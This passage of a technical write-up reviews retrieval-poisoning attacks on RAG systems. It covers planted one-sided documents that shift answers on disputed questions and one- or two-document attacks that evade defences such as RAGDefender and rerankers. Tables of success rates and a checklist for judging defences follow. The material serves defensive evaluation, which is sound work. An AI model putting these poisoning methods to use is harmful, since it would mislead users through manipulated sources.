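An attacker doesn't have to use copies. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted documents that each argued one side of a disputed public question. Two people checked 252 of them and, after review, judged that all were one-sided and that their sources supported their claims.

A near-duplicate filter set at a cosine similarity of 0.95 would have flagged none of the 588 planted documents and six of the 1,478 human-written ones, including two empty entries. A lower threshold might not help much, because the median similarity to the nearest neighbour was 0.80 for planted documents and 0.77 for human-written ones. These figures come from one encoder and compare documents only within each group, so some planted documents may still have been close to the human-written passages they drew on.

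The planted documents changed the answers. Each answer scored +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The average over 210 questions was 0.04 without planted documents. When planted documents made up about 19% of the debate material on each topic, the average moved to 0.37 in one direction and −0.33 in the other. An attack success rate can't measure this shift because none of the questions has a single correct answer.

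The attacker's share of the top-k was also a poor guide. Choosing results that differ from one another left an average of 0.90 opposing planted documents among the five results and scored −0.15. Balancing supporting and opposing documents left slightly more, 0.99, but scored 0.04.

For questions like these, the clean test has to measure the quality of answers instead of their accuracy. A language model compared answers with and without the full defence (the balancing rule plus a prompt), without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, the defence raised coverage of the arguments by 0.51 and hardly changed support from the sources.

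#### Attacks with one or two documents

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that plants two documents with different content among ten results. The table shows the attack's success rates with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model.

| Defence | What it looks for | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 90% | 83% |
| RAGDefender | Passages that resemble one another | 29% | 24% | 42% |
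| FilterRAG | Too many words from the question | 41% | 15% | 57% |
| RAGForensics | Passages a language model judges harmful | 48% | 51% | 54% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Passages that contradict the rest | 57% | 79% | 76% |
| AVFilter | Passages that draw unusual attention from the model | 72% | 75% | 60% |

RAGDefender did best on two of the three question sets, so looking for similar passages still helped. But in the same test, it reduced the success rate of Zou and colleagues' older attack to 1%, 13% and 7%. A team that tested only that attack would have thought the defence much stronger than it is. ReliabilityRAG's result is more surprising, because two planted passages out of ten is within the range it handled well in simulations.

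The paper also reports a bypass rate, calculated only from attacks that had succeeded without a defence. In one experiment, with AVFilter on Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 17% and a bypass rate of 52%. Comparing one team's success rate with another's bypass rate would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

As a countermeasure, Zhang and colleagues had the model answer from each document separately and took a majority vote. This reduced the attack's success but noticeably lowered clean accuracy on HotpotQA, where a question usually needs facts from several documents. A clean test set therefore needs some questions that can't be answered from a single document.

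Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that an ordinary reranker, a slower model that reorders the retrieved passages, stops many older attacks. On Natural Questions, it reduced the success rate of Zou and colleagues' attack from 73% to 35%, and that of another attack from 86% to 3%. These tests used Llama 3 8B, a small model. The paper's own attack, with five planted documents per question, still succeeded often:

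| Defence, in addition to the reranker | Attack success | Correct answers | Minutes per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 10% | 3.4 |
| RobustRAG | 69% | 16% | 25.3 |
| TrustRAG | 48% | 26% | 16.8 |

The system answered only 37% of the questions correctly without an attack, so the accuracy of 26% is not as bad as it looks. With a single planted document, the attack succeeded on 59% of Natural Questions targets and 32% of MS MARCO targets. A single document has no copies to group, so a defence based on cluster size can't lower those rates.

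### A checklist for judging another team's defence

- Did the team test all four kinds of copy, in several group sizes, added both at once and over weeks?
- Did it include a single planted document, recent attacks, and an attacker who knew the encoder, the method and the thresholds?
- Did the honest sets include independent documents that agree, and is there a false-positive rate for each set?
- Is that rate per pair, per document, per cluster or per query, and how many separate honest cases does it rest on?
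- Did the team fix the thresholds before measuring detection, and on different documents?
- What exactly counts as a successful attack?
- Are there results with and without the attack, and with and without the defence, on the same questions?
- What share of answers was neither correct nor the attacker's?
- Has anyone repeated the test with the encoder and documents now in use?
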